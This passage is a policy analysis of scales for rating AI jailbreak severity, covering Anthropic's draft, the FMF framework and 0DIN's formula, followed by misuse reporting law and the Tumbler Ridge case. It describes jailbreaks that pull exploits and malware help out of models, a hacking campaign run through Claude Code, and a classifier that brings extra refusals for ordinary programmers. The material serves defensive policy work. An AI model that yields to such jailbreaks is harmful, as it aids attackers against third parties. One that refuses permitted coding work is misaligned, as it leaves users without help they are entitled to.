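Anthropic promised to tell the US government quickly about "significant" jailbreaks. In June, Anthropic and the administration could not agree on how serious the Amazon finding was, so they might also disagree about whether the promise covers such a finding. Until both sides use the same test for "significant," officials cannot tell whether Anthropic has kept its promise.

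A severity rating could supply that test by scoring how dangerous a jailbreak is, and so how fast the developer must deal with it. Software security has had such a score for nearly two decades, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) recounts. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each software flaw from 0 to 10, so that vendors, security teams and regulators can discuss it in the same terms.

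In June developers and governments had no agreed method for deciding which jailbreaks were urgent. The US government has a method for scoring cyber incidents, which US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* illustrates, but it rates factors such as an attack's functional impact, so it didn't fit the Amazon case, in which researchers had not carried out an attack. Officials wanted the June talks to produce a procedure for future cases. Anthropic published a draft method in July, and the FMF released a framework in November. Both cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

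### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic calls its scale Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) and describes it as an early draft, written with feedback from industry partners and the government. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

A rater gives the jailbreak points on four criteria:

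- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. If only some of the output works and an expert has to pick it out, the score is lower.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
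- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse. A jailbreak rates highly on capability gain if even an experienced hacker would benefit from it. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models someone needs to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak could be very valuable to an expert hacker and still take a lot of patient prompting.

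The rater adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which the rater can then raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the model has produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer won't have a fix soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another that is still open. If capability gain is 0, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

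Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", so adding points fits the usual idea of risk as harm multiplied by likelihood, because adding on a logarithmic scale is the same as multiplying. If each extra point on any criterion multiplies the danger by the same factor, *k*, then a jailbreak with scores *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* is dangerous in proportion to *k*ᵃ × *k*ᵇ × *k*ᶜ × *k*ᵈ, which depends only on the sum *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. This also explains why capability gain needs its own rule. A score of 0 multiplies the danger by one, so without the rule a useless but famous jailbreak could still get a fairly high total. The main weakness of adding points is that it assumes a point of discoverability matters exactly as much as a point of capability gain.

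Anthropic's worked examples imagine a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw from 2021 in Log4j, software that programs use to keep logs. According to *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025), Log4j is part of millions of devices, and the flaw made it fairly easy for attackers to run their own code on them. Two of the examples are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found the flaw, and the jailbreak rates as more severe. In the third, a present-day model finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain and the level are both 0, although the model has done essentially the same thing.

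Anthropic already uses the criteria to assess techniques that researchers send to its HackerOne programme, according to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog. Anthropic made its promise to the government before it had published any severity levels, so "significant" in the promise doesn't refer to one. A rule that every jailbreak rated CJS-2 or above counts as significant would give officials something they could check, at least if they could also see how Anthropic reached the rating.

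### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The FMF's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 has much the same structure. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents "strikingly similar" and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the FMF, though it could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the FMF's version. The other founders are Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so this version has the backing of a group that includes Anthropic's closest rival.

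Raters score a jailbreak on four components, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating from low to critical.

The FMF treats capability gain as the most important component and uses it to set both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. A jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability can't get a high rating, even if it is broad and easy to find. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps knock a website offline, which attackers can already pay someone to do. If a jailbreak scores 0, the developer should still handle it under its ordinary usage policies and the usual cybersecurity ratings.

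As of early December 2026, the industry has a proposal for a common scale but hasn't adopted one. The FMF is taking comments on the framework until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime. Business Standard reports that the FMF will also test the framework against different jailbreaks.

| | Anthropic's draft (July 2026) | FMF framework 1.0 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4, from the sum of four scores | Low to critical, from a severity score plus a likelihood score |
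| No capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Capability gain limits the whole rating; ordinary policies apply |
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Abilities similar to those of the same model without safeguards |
| Lowest breadth or scope | Works on a single software flaw | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted |
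| Ease of use | Effort and skill needed to get from the technique to a working attack | The same, with more weight on how far the attack runs by itself |
| Hardest to find | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Very high computing costs, privileged access or specialised infrastructure |
| Status | Early draft, open to criticism | Open for comment until 21 December; not yet to be relied on |

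The change at the top of the capability scale could matter a good deal, because two jailbreaks with the same score under the FMF's version could differ greatly in the harm they make possible. Anthropic compares the output with what a human expert can do, which is the same standard for every model. According to Tom's Hardware, the FMF compares the jailbroken model with the same model without its safeguards. A top score would then mean that the safeguards had failed completely, but a complete failure is much more dangerous in a model like Mythos 5 than in one that is only slightly better than existing tools.

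The FMF's change to discoverability looks like an improvement because it scores how hard a jailbreak is to find, regardless of whether the finder will keep it secret. Under Anthropic's wording, a jailbreak can score 0 because the person who found it has agreed not to disclose it, even if a determined attacker could find it in an afternoon. A developer with a strict non-disclosure agreement would therefore tend to get lower severity ratings.

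### Two cases scored

The scores in this table are the author's illustration, and neither Anthropic nor the FMF has endorsed them. The Amazon finding appears twice because its rating depends on whose account the rater accepts. Anthropic says weaker models could do the same things. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said the bypass opened the way to Mythos's cyber capabilities.

In a hypothetical example of a universal jailbreak, someone posts a prompt on a public forum, and a novice pastes it into a model as capable as Mythos 5. The model then finds unknown software flaws and, as a separate task, writes malware, both at an expert's level and without further help.

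| Criterion | Amazon finding, on Anthropic's account | Amazon finding, on Sacks's account | Invented universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | CJS 0; FMF 0 | CJS 4; FMF 3 | CJS 4; FMF 3 |
| Breadth or scope | No effect | CJS 1; FMF 1 | CJS full marks; FMF 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation or deployment | No effect | CJS 1; FMF 1 | CJS full marks; FMF 3 |
| Discoverability or ease of discovery | No effect | CJS 0; FMF 1 | CJS full marks; FMF 3 |
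| Result | CJS-0; bottom of the FMF scale | CJS 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6 points; FMF (3 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 6 points | CJS-4; FMF (3 + 3) + (3 + 3) = 12 points, critical |

The two sixes in the middle column aren't comparable because the methods use different scales. The low scores above them are guesses based on limited public information. Amazon's researchers got several software flaws and one exploit out of the model, which suggests some breadth. They found the bypass within days of the launch, so it can't have been extremely hard to discover, but they reported it privately, which scores 0 under Anthropic's wording.

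Changing any of those guesses by a point would make little difference. Nearly the whole gap between the first two columns comes from capability gain, which is what Anthropic and the administration disagreed about. A shared scale in June would have narrowed the argument to a testable question without settling it. The question was whether other available models could do the same things, and Anthropic did test that. The administration could have replied that the same technique would work on harder targets, but it would then have had to show this.

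Even by Anthropic's account, the finding is slightly less clear than a score of 0 makes it look. In the July post that contains the draft, Anthropic also sorts cyber requests into four categories. Prohibited use includes ransomware and other malware. Dual use means work that serves both attackers and defenders. The high-risk kind includes penetration testing and writing exploits, and the low-risk kind includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign use includes debugging and installing patches. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block all prohibited and high-risk requests, and the model also blocks much of the low-risk category as a precaution.

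The flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon are in Anthropic's low-risk category if weaker models can find them too. But Anthropic puts exploit development in the high-risk category whether or not other models can do it, and Amazon's researchers obtained one exploit demonstration. Anthropic may not have meant the category to cover a small demonstration, but by its categories, the jailbreak seems to have reached something the company meant to block. The jailbreak still counts for nothing on the severity scale, because all eight models in Anthropic's tests could do the same.

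A recent universal jailbreak makes the invented case more plausible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in which FAR.AI's July tests found no universal jailbreak. But a jailbreak isn't rated critical just because it is universal. CNAS cites "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked on almost any forbidden request, from hacking to biological weapons. It was public and needed no skill. The model probably offered attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, so the jailbreak would score close to 0 by either method.

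### What CVSS users learned

The jailbreak scales borrow openly from CVSS, so its record is the best available guide to how they will work in practice.

Adding points can give the same score to jailbreaks that security experts might well not consider equally urgent. Under the FMF's method, a universal jailbreak that takes extensive resources to find and needs an expert to steer it would score (3 + 3) + (0 + 0) = 6, the same as the Amazon finding on Sacks's account. The designers of the current CVSS dealt with this problem by relying on expert comparisons. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), they sorted about 15 million possible combinations of inputs into 270 groups, had experts compare examples from each, and used the comparisons to rank the groups by severity. They then asked experts where in the ranking to draw the lines between severity labels. The FMF could do the same on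 a much smaller scale, since four components with four possible scores each allow only 256 combinations.

Even with better weights, two people could enter different scores for the same jailbreak, because much is left to their judgment, including what counts as "little effort" and which existing tools to compare with. Measurements would be better where possible. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports that in FAR.AI's July tests, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI had spent more than $14,200 without finding one. Dollar thresholds for ease of discovery would leave much less room for argument. The FMF could also give the same set of old jailbreaks to raters at several companies and publish how far apart their scores were.

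The most harmful mistake with CVSS was to treat severity as if it were risk. A CVSS base score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory. It doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US government nevertheless used base scores for years to set repair deadlines for its agencies. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced those rules with a decision method that considers these factors. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber says EPSS can give organisations the same protection as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work.

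A high score is also less informative when many flaws have one. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 software flaws of high or critical severity that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Log4Shell received a 10.0, the highest score CVSS allows (Dark Reading, *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?*). A security team with hundreds of critical flaws needs another way to decide where to start.

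The jailbreak scales are better than a CVSS base score in one respect, because half of their criteria concern how likely an attack is. But these criteria are predictions, and none of them covers whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their operations. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can search its logs for a reported technique, which most software vendors can't do with their products. A weaker jailbreak found in a criminal group's accounts probably deserves attention before a stronger one that only its finder has used. Under Anthropic's draft, a rater could raise a jailbreak's level because attackers are already using it, though the company doesn't list this among its examples.

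The scales also don't account for where the model is running. To use Resilient Cyber's example, the same jailbreak is more dangerous in a model that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. According to Business Standard, Microsoft, a founding member of the FMF, says that people should judge an incident's severity by its consequences and not by the technique alone. A developer can't know every customer's set-up when it rates a jailbreak, so customers would have to adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never adjusted their CVSS scores.

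A rating also leaves out the drawbacks of a fix. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that firms must weigh the benefits their models bring to defenders, since many cyber abilities help both attackers and defenders. None of the criteria in its jailbreak framework account for those benefits. That is reasonable for a measure of danger, but it means that a high score can't by itself justify a drastic fix. By Anthropic's own estimate, its June classifier blocked a minor jailbreak but also led to more refusals for ordinary programmers.

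### Developers who grade themselves

Under Anthropic's draft, a model's developer can score a jailbreak of its own model, and the draft doesn't appoint anyone to check the score. Resilient Cyber warns that people will doubt a framework owned by the companies it evaluates, just as they doubt the software vendors that score their own flaws.

The incentive to underrate severity is probably stronger for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. A software vendor that admits to a critical flaw suffers some embarrassment and ships a patch, but in June 2026 the government withdrew two of a frontier developer's models over a jailbreak the developer thought trivial. If a CJS-3 rating might lead to export controls and a CJS-1 rating means a quiet repair, even entirely honest staff are under pressure to choose the lower rating.

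The rule that a rater may raise a level but never lower it prevents a manager from reducing a total of "high" to "medium" for convenience. But it doesn't protect the scores that make up the total, and a 0 for capability gain ends the process before there is a total. Anthropic's position on the Amazon finding amounted, more or less, to a 0 for capability gain. That position may well have been correct, since Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who read Amazon's paper, agreed with the company about the substance. Still, a 0 is the most convenient answer for the developer and also ends the inquiry, so someone other than the developer needs to review it.

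The simplest remedy is for developers to send the government all four scores and the reasons for them, even for jailbreaks they rate 0. Officials could then notice, without seeing the prompts, that a comparison had left out an obvious model or that one company never rated anything above low. Reporting every jailbreak would produce a lot of paperwork about trivial ones, so a sample might be enough.

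Resilient Cyber would prefer to move the scale to an independent body, ideally OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guides to software security. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for flaws in AI systems, called AIVSS, which covers many problems besides jailbreaks and has reached version 0.8. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the NSA and NIST are also represented among the founding members, so developers would still take part but wouldn't own the resulting scale.

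Outsiders have also begun to test models at their own expense. Gray Swan (2026), a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, launched a public tracker on 1 December with 17 sets of tests. It also does private evaluations for AI developers, but it says that it pays for the public ones itself, keeps full control of the findings and has published a policy on conflicts of interest. It built 12 of the tests with Nvidia, which makes models of its own. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that one of Nvidia's models came last on resistance to hidden malicious instructions, failing 94.3% of the time. The partnership therefore doesn't seem to have biased the results in Nvidia's favour. The tracker measures how well models resist attacks in general and doesn't rate individual jailbreaks, but the same kind of company could rate them.

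### A score that falls over time

Both methods compare a jailbroken model with whatever else attackers can use at the time. As other models improve, the same jailbreak scores lower, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell examples.

A good argument for this is that blocking help in one model protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help from a dozen other places, and it makes that model worse for defenders. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find. It is content to let the model find the rest, because defenders can then fix them. A developer could use a falling score to decide when to relax a classifier that blocks too much.

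But the score measures only how much one jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. It usually falls because attackers have more tools, so it can reach 0 while the world becomes more dangerous. An official who watched the ratings drop over a year might conclude that safeguards were improving when several weaker models had caught up.

The baseline also depends on other companies' carelessness. If any model that attackers can easily jailbreak counts as an existing tool, then a developer that neglects its safeguards lowers the severity of jailbreaks at every other company. Taken to its limit, this becomes circular. Suppose that one jailbreak works on the two best models in the world. Each company could point to the other's jailbroken model as an alternative and give its own a capability gain of 0, though together they have handed attackers something entirely new. The frameworks could avoid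 this by leaving out of the comparison any model that the same jailbreak affects. A rival scale takes the opposite approach to the problem. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a bounty programme for AI flaws gives a jailbreak more points for each additional company and model it works on:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of companies affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × quality of the forbidden output)

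In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on seven of ten models, across three of five companies and two of three subjects, with output of 80% quality. It scores 6.95 out of 10. This method isn't circular, but it doesn't measure capability gain, so a jailbreak that gets every model to reproduce something from a public textbook could score very well.

When a jailbreak's rating depends on a comparison with other models, it needs a date and a list of those models, because the comparison changes as new models appear. In June, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. By the start of December, Gray Swan's tracker included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A jailbreak rated high in the summer may deserve a different rating by the winter, so someone has to decide how often to review the ratings.

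### Biological and chemical weapons

Neither method covers jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons, although the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has long counted these among the most serious risks. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists three areas of concern: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act or improve themselves autonomously. The FMF's jailbreak framework covers only one of these areas.

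OpenAI and Anthropic grade jailbreaks on secret scales. 0DIN's scale is public and scores how much forbidden content a model puts out, from 0 to 100. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how the scale came to include chemical and biological threats in March 2026. The scores are useful for comparing jailbreaks, but they don't measure how much closer the content brings anyone to a weapon.

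The cyber criteria would be hard to apply to biology. Anthropic could compare Fable 5 with weaker models by checking whether an exploit worked, which is easy and harmless. Nobody can check a recipe for a pathogen that way. Raters would have to rely on specialists' judgement. The specialists would disagree more often and couldn't publish their reasons in full, because explaining why one answer is more dangerous than another would help an attacker. The argument for a moving baseline is also weaker in biology. Help with finding software flaws lets defenders repair them, often within days, but a society can't protect itself against a new disease that quickly, so there is less to gain from unblocking information that another model already provides.

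These difficulties call for a cruder scale, perhaps with three levels and a rule that any universal jailbreak in this area counts as significant. FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold would work as a definition of universal. The need is already real, since iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure. For now, a developer that promises to report significant jailbreaks decides for itself which ones are significant, even in this area, where a mistake could kill the most people.

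## What may a company tell a government about its users?

Anthropic promised to notify the US government about both jailbreaks and misuse patterns, which raise different legal problems. A developer can usually explain a jailbreak to an official without mentioning any user, because a jailbreak is a fact about a model. A useful report on a misuse pattern may have to include what someone typed or who that person is, and privacy law restricts sharing either. When hackers' accounts reveal a new jailbreak, the developer can sometimes send the government the technique and leave out the accounts.

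### How developers find misuse

Detection usually starts with classifiers, which can block a request and flag the account for review. A single flagged request is weak evidence of misuse, because novelists, security staff and worried parents also ask about violence and hacking. Employees read more of the account's history before deciding whether to ban the user or tell anyone outside the company. They also look for linked accounts, such as those sharing a payment card, phone number or network address, because banned users often return under another name.

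Users can also report jailbreaks and other safety problems to an email address listed in Anthropic (2026). But staff can review only the conversations that the company has stored. Anthropic has eligible outside evaluators use settings that prevent storage. This keeps test material secure, but it also means staff can't review the conversations later if an evaluator misuses the access.

### What threat reports contain

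Developers publish some of what they find. A survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, lists eight reports on misuse from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025, two from Anthropic and one from Google. It lists none on frontier models from Meta or xAI. OpenAI's reports name some of the groups behind the misuse, give the number of accounts the company banned and describe tactics such as phishing and influence campaigns. Anthropic's describe attempts to misuse Claude and how the company detected and responded to them. Google's covers attempts to use its Gemini models for deception and cyber operations, by users ranging from scammers to state-aligned groups.

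In mid-September 2025, Anthropic staff noticed suspicious activity and traced it to accounts that were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It passed information to the authorities within about ten days of noticing the activity, while it was still working out how far the campaign extended. Anthropic made the case public in November and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

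The public learned of the attack two months after its first signs. Security researchers complained that the published report left out technical details, such as network addresses and malware signatures, that would have helped other defenders look for the same attackers. Officials may have received those details privately, and Anthropic has since promised to give officials its threat reports before publication.

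Few people would object on privacy grounds to a report about foreign spies. Deciding what to do about an ordinary customer who may be dangerous is much harder, and US law gives companies only partial guidance.

### The Stored Communications Act

The main American limit on what a company may volunteer is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with email and rented computing in mind. The Act distinguishes the contents of messages from account records, such as names, network addresses and payment details. Unless an exception applies, a provider that the Act covers may not disclose stored contents to anyone, and may give account records to private parties but not to the government. A developer that the Act covers could therefore tell a rival which accounts it had banned, but would need an exception to tell the FBI.

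Several exceptions matter for misuse reports:

- In an emergency, the company may give a government agency the relevant messages and records. It must believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.
- The company may disclose messages with the user's consent. It could argue that users consented by accepting its terms of service, though a court might not treat a sentence deep in the terms as real consent.
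- The company may disclose what it needs to in order to protect its own rights or property. This suits a case in which hackers attack the developer's own systems better than one in which a user threatens a stranger.
- If the company comes across evidence of a crime inadvertently, it may pass the messages to the police. A company that scans conversations for such evidence would struggle to call the discovery inadvertent.

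The emergency exception allows a company to disclose information but doesn't require it to. In 2002 Congress removed the word "immediate" from the clause on message contents, so the danger no longer has to be immediate, but the company must still believe that disclosure can't wait.

Whether the Act covers chatbot conversations is unsettled. It applies to services that let users send and receive messages, and to services that store or process data for the public. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue did not become a communication service just because customers sent messages to its website. A chatbot user also writes to the company's own system rather than to another person, so a developer could argue that it is the recipient of the messages. But someone who keeps years of documents and conversations in a chatbot account closely resembles a storage service's customer.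 Even then, the Act protects contents held by a storage or processing service only if the company has no authority to look at them for purposes other than storage or processing, and a developer that trains its models on users' chats may not meet that condition.

If the Act doesn't apply, a developer may disclose much more, subject mainly to its privacy policy and state law. A cautious company would probably follow the Act anyway, because users can sue over violations.

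### When a private search becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It also applies to a company that acts as the government's agent, but not to one that reads its customers' conversations for its own reasons and then reports a crime. To tell the two apart, courts generally consider whether officials knew of the search and allowed it, and whether the company meant to help them or had its own purposes.

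Officials can turn a private search into a government search without ordering it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered drug tests that federal rules allowed but did not require railways to carry out. It held that the Fourth Amendment applied because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing and made plain that it wanted the tests done and the results shared with it.

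A defendant whom Anthropic had reported could cite that case. According to press accounts, the company agreed to report "any malicious activity" while the June export controls were still in force. Anthropic could answer that it had monitored accounts since long before June to protect its business and the public. That argument would probably succeed for routine monitoring, since courts have mostly accepted it from email companies that scan for images of child abuse. The argument would be weaker if officials had asked Anthropic to search particular accounts.

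After a purely private search, the police may repeat what the company did but need a warrant to go further. Courts disagree about how this rule applies to automated scanning. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court in California held that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result a year earlier. It is safer for a chatbot developer to have an employee read the flagged conversation and to send the police only what that employee has read.

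The usual penalty for an unlawful search is that prosecutors can't use the evidence, so a warning could still prevent an attack even if it later weakened the prosecution's case. The issue hardly arises with foreign hackers, because the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners outside the United States.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes it easier for companies to share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the federal government. These indicators are information that describes or identifies a threat to computer systems. The Act has the same initials as the agency CISA but is separate from it. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) explains that the Act also authorises companies to monitor their own systems for a cybersecurity purpose "notwithstanding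 any other provision of law", a phrase that overrides privacy statutes that might forbid it.

A company that follows the Act's procedures gets protection from lawsuits. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) adds that the government must keep commercial information confidential, that sharing doesn't waive legal privilege, and that the Act includes an exemption from competition law. In return, the company must remove personal information it knows isn't directly related to the threat. When it shares with the federal government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to be protected from lawsuits, so a developer that told only the Commerce Department's testing centre about a threat might not be protected.

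The definition of an indicator includes software vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a "security control", a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. A safety classifier instead stops the model from helping someone do harm elsewhere, and a jailbreak can defeat it without damaging the developer's systems or exposing any data. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, and many jailbreaks do only that. The table applies the definition to five cases, though a court might read it differently.

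| What the developer knows | Is it a cyber threat indicator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses and malware that a hacking group uses | Yes | They identify an attack on computer systems |
| A jailbreak that hackers are using in a current attack | Probably | It is part of how they carry out the attack |
| A jailbreak of cyber safeguards that a researcher found in testing | Doubtful | Nobody is attacking a system, and the safeguard protects other people's systems |
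| A jailbreak that gets help with biological weapons | Almost certainly not | The danger is to people and doesn't involve a computer system |
| A user's plan to shoot people | No | The danger has nothing to do with cybersecurity |

Amazon's June finding belongs in the third row. If Anthropic had reported the finding to the government under the Act, the company could not have been sure of the Act's protection. Privacy law would still have been little obstacle, because a description of the jailbreak needn't include any customer's messages.

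The Act's future is also uncertain. It expired on 30 September 2025. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*, Congress revived it that autumn until 30 January 2026, and it then lapsed again for a few days. President Trump signed a retroactive extension on 3 February. A further temporary extension keeps it in force until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

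The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate has not begun to debate its version. The definition alone would not make a jailbreak a cyber threat indicator. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, says any long-term renewal must include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). Another stopgap budget looked inevitable at the end of November, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, but the Act will stay in force only if Congress extends it too.

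Industry groups lobbying for an extension of the Act told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, would be "fundamentally at risk" without it (Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026)). They may have overstated the danger, because Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the Act's first lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing. But companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the Act, and they might be more careful if they stopped expecting that.

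### Europe and China

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, including sharing it. Its preamble recognises a company's legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the relevant authorities in individual cases. The company must weigh that interest against the user's rights and send no more data than the purpose requires. It could probably justify a report about one credible threat, but a continuous feed of suspicious conversations would be much harder to defend. Sending a European user's data to an American agency must also comply with the GDPR's rules on transfers outside the EU.

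China has gone much further toward mandatory reporting. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report users' misuse to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### The banned account in Canada

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Five of the dead were children at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content but had not told the police.

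Automated tools had flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *OpenAI sperrte Konto der Kanada-Verdächtigen acht Monate vor Amoklauf*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, she had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged managers to alert the police. OpenAI's rule at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before referring a user to police, and the company decided the account didn't meet it. It also said that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns (CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026)).

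Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that the shooter got past the systems meant to stop banned users from returning to ChatGPT. OpenAI found her second account only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had announced her name. It then shared the account with investigators.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's leaders to a meeting on 24 February and came away disappointed, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to them that the company would set up a direct contact with Canadian police and get better at detecting repeat offenders. It had also lowered its threshold for referring users to police. The Next Web (2026) reports that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of planned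 violence before OpenAI will consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that under the new rule the company would have referred the shooter's account, which it banned in June.

OpenAI says it made some of its policy changes "several months" before the letter (AFP's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats*, 2026). If the new threshold was already in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have caught the account by rechecking its earlier bans. The federal AI minister's office said OpenAI has since reviewed past cases, but in September it said it was too early to call the company's measures sufficient. The Canadian AI Safety Institute was still reviewing OpenAI's practices then (Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

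The direct line to the RCMP may also conflict with American law. The Stored Communications Act defines a governmental entity as a US federal, state or local body, so its emergency exception, read literally, doesn't let a company send message contents directly to foreign police. OpenAI could send them through the FBI, rely on users' consent, or take the view that the Act doesn't cover chatbots. The lower threshold may cause problems even within the United States, because the less a company knows about the target and timing of an attack, the harder it is to say in good faith that there is an emergency that can't wait.

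### What has changed in Canadian law

Canada's digital safety bill, introduced in June 2026, has not yet become law. A parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses on 1 December (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*), and the bill still has to pass both the House of Commons and the Senate.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would not directly require companies to tell the police about dangerous users. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service staffed by people. The company would also have to give a new regulator the number of times it notified the police, the circumstances of each notification, and its criteria, "if any", for making them, so a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

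Another clause would let the government make regulations on how companies must deal with users who express such intentions. The clause might be broad enough for the government to later require companies to notify the police, with much less parliamentary debate than a statute would get. Geist, a law professor, told the committee that the bill leaves many issues to regulation.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked for changes to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, but the federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to them. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agrees that the Code doesn't need changing. He expects the new duties in Bill C-34 to make such cases easier to argue in court (CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026)).

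The province sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging that the company should have alerted the police. Survivors and victims' families have also sued, and no court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

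### Should companies refer users earlier?

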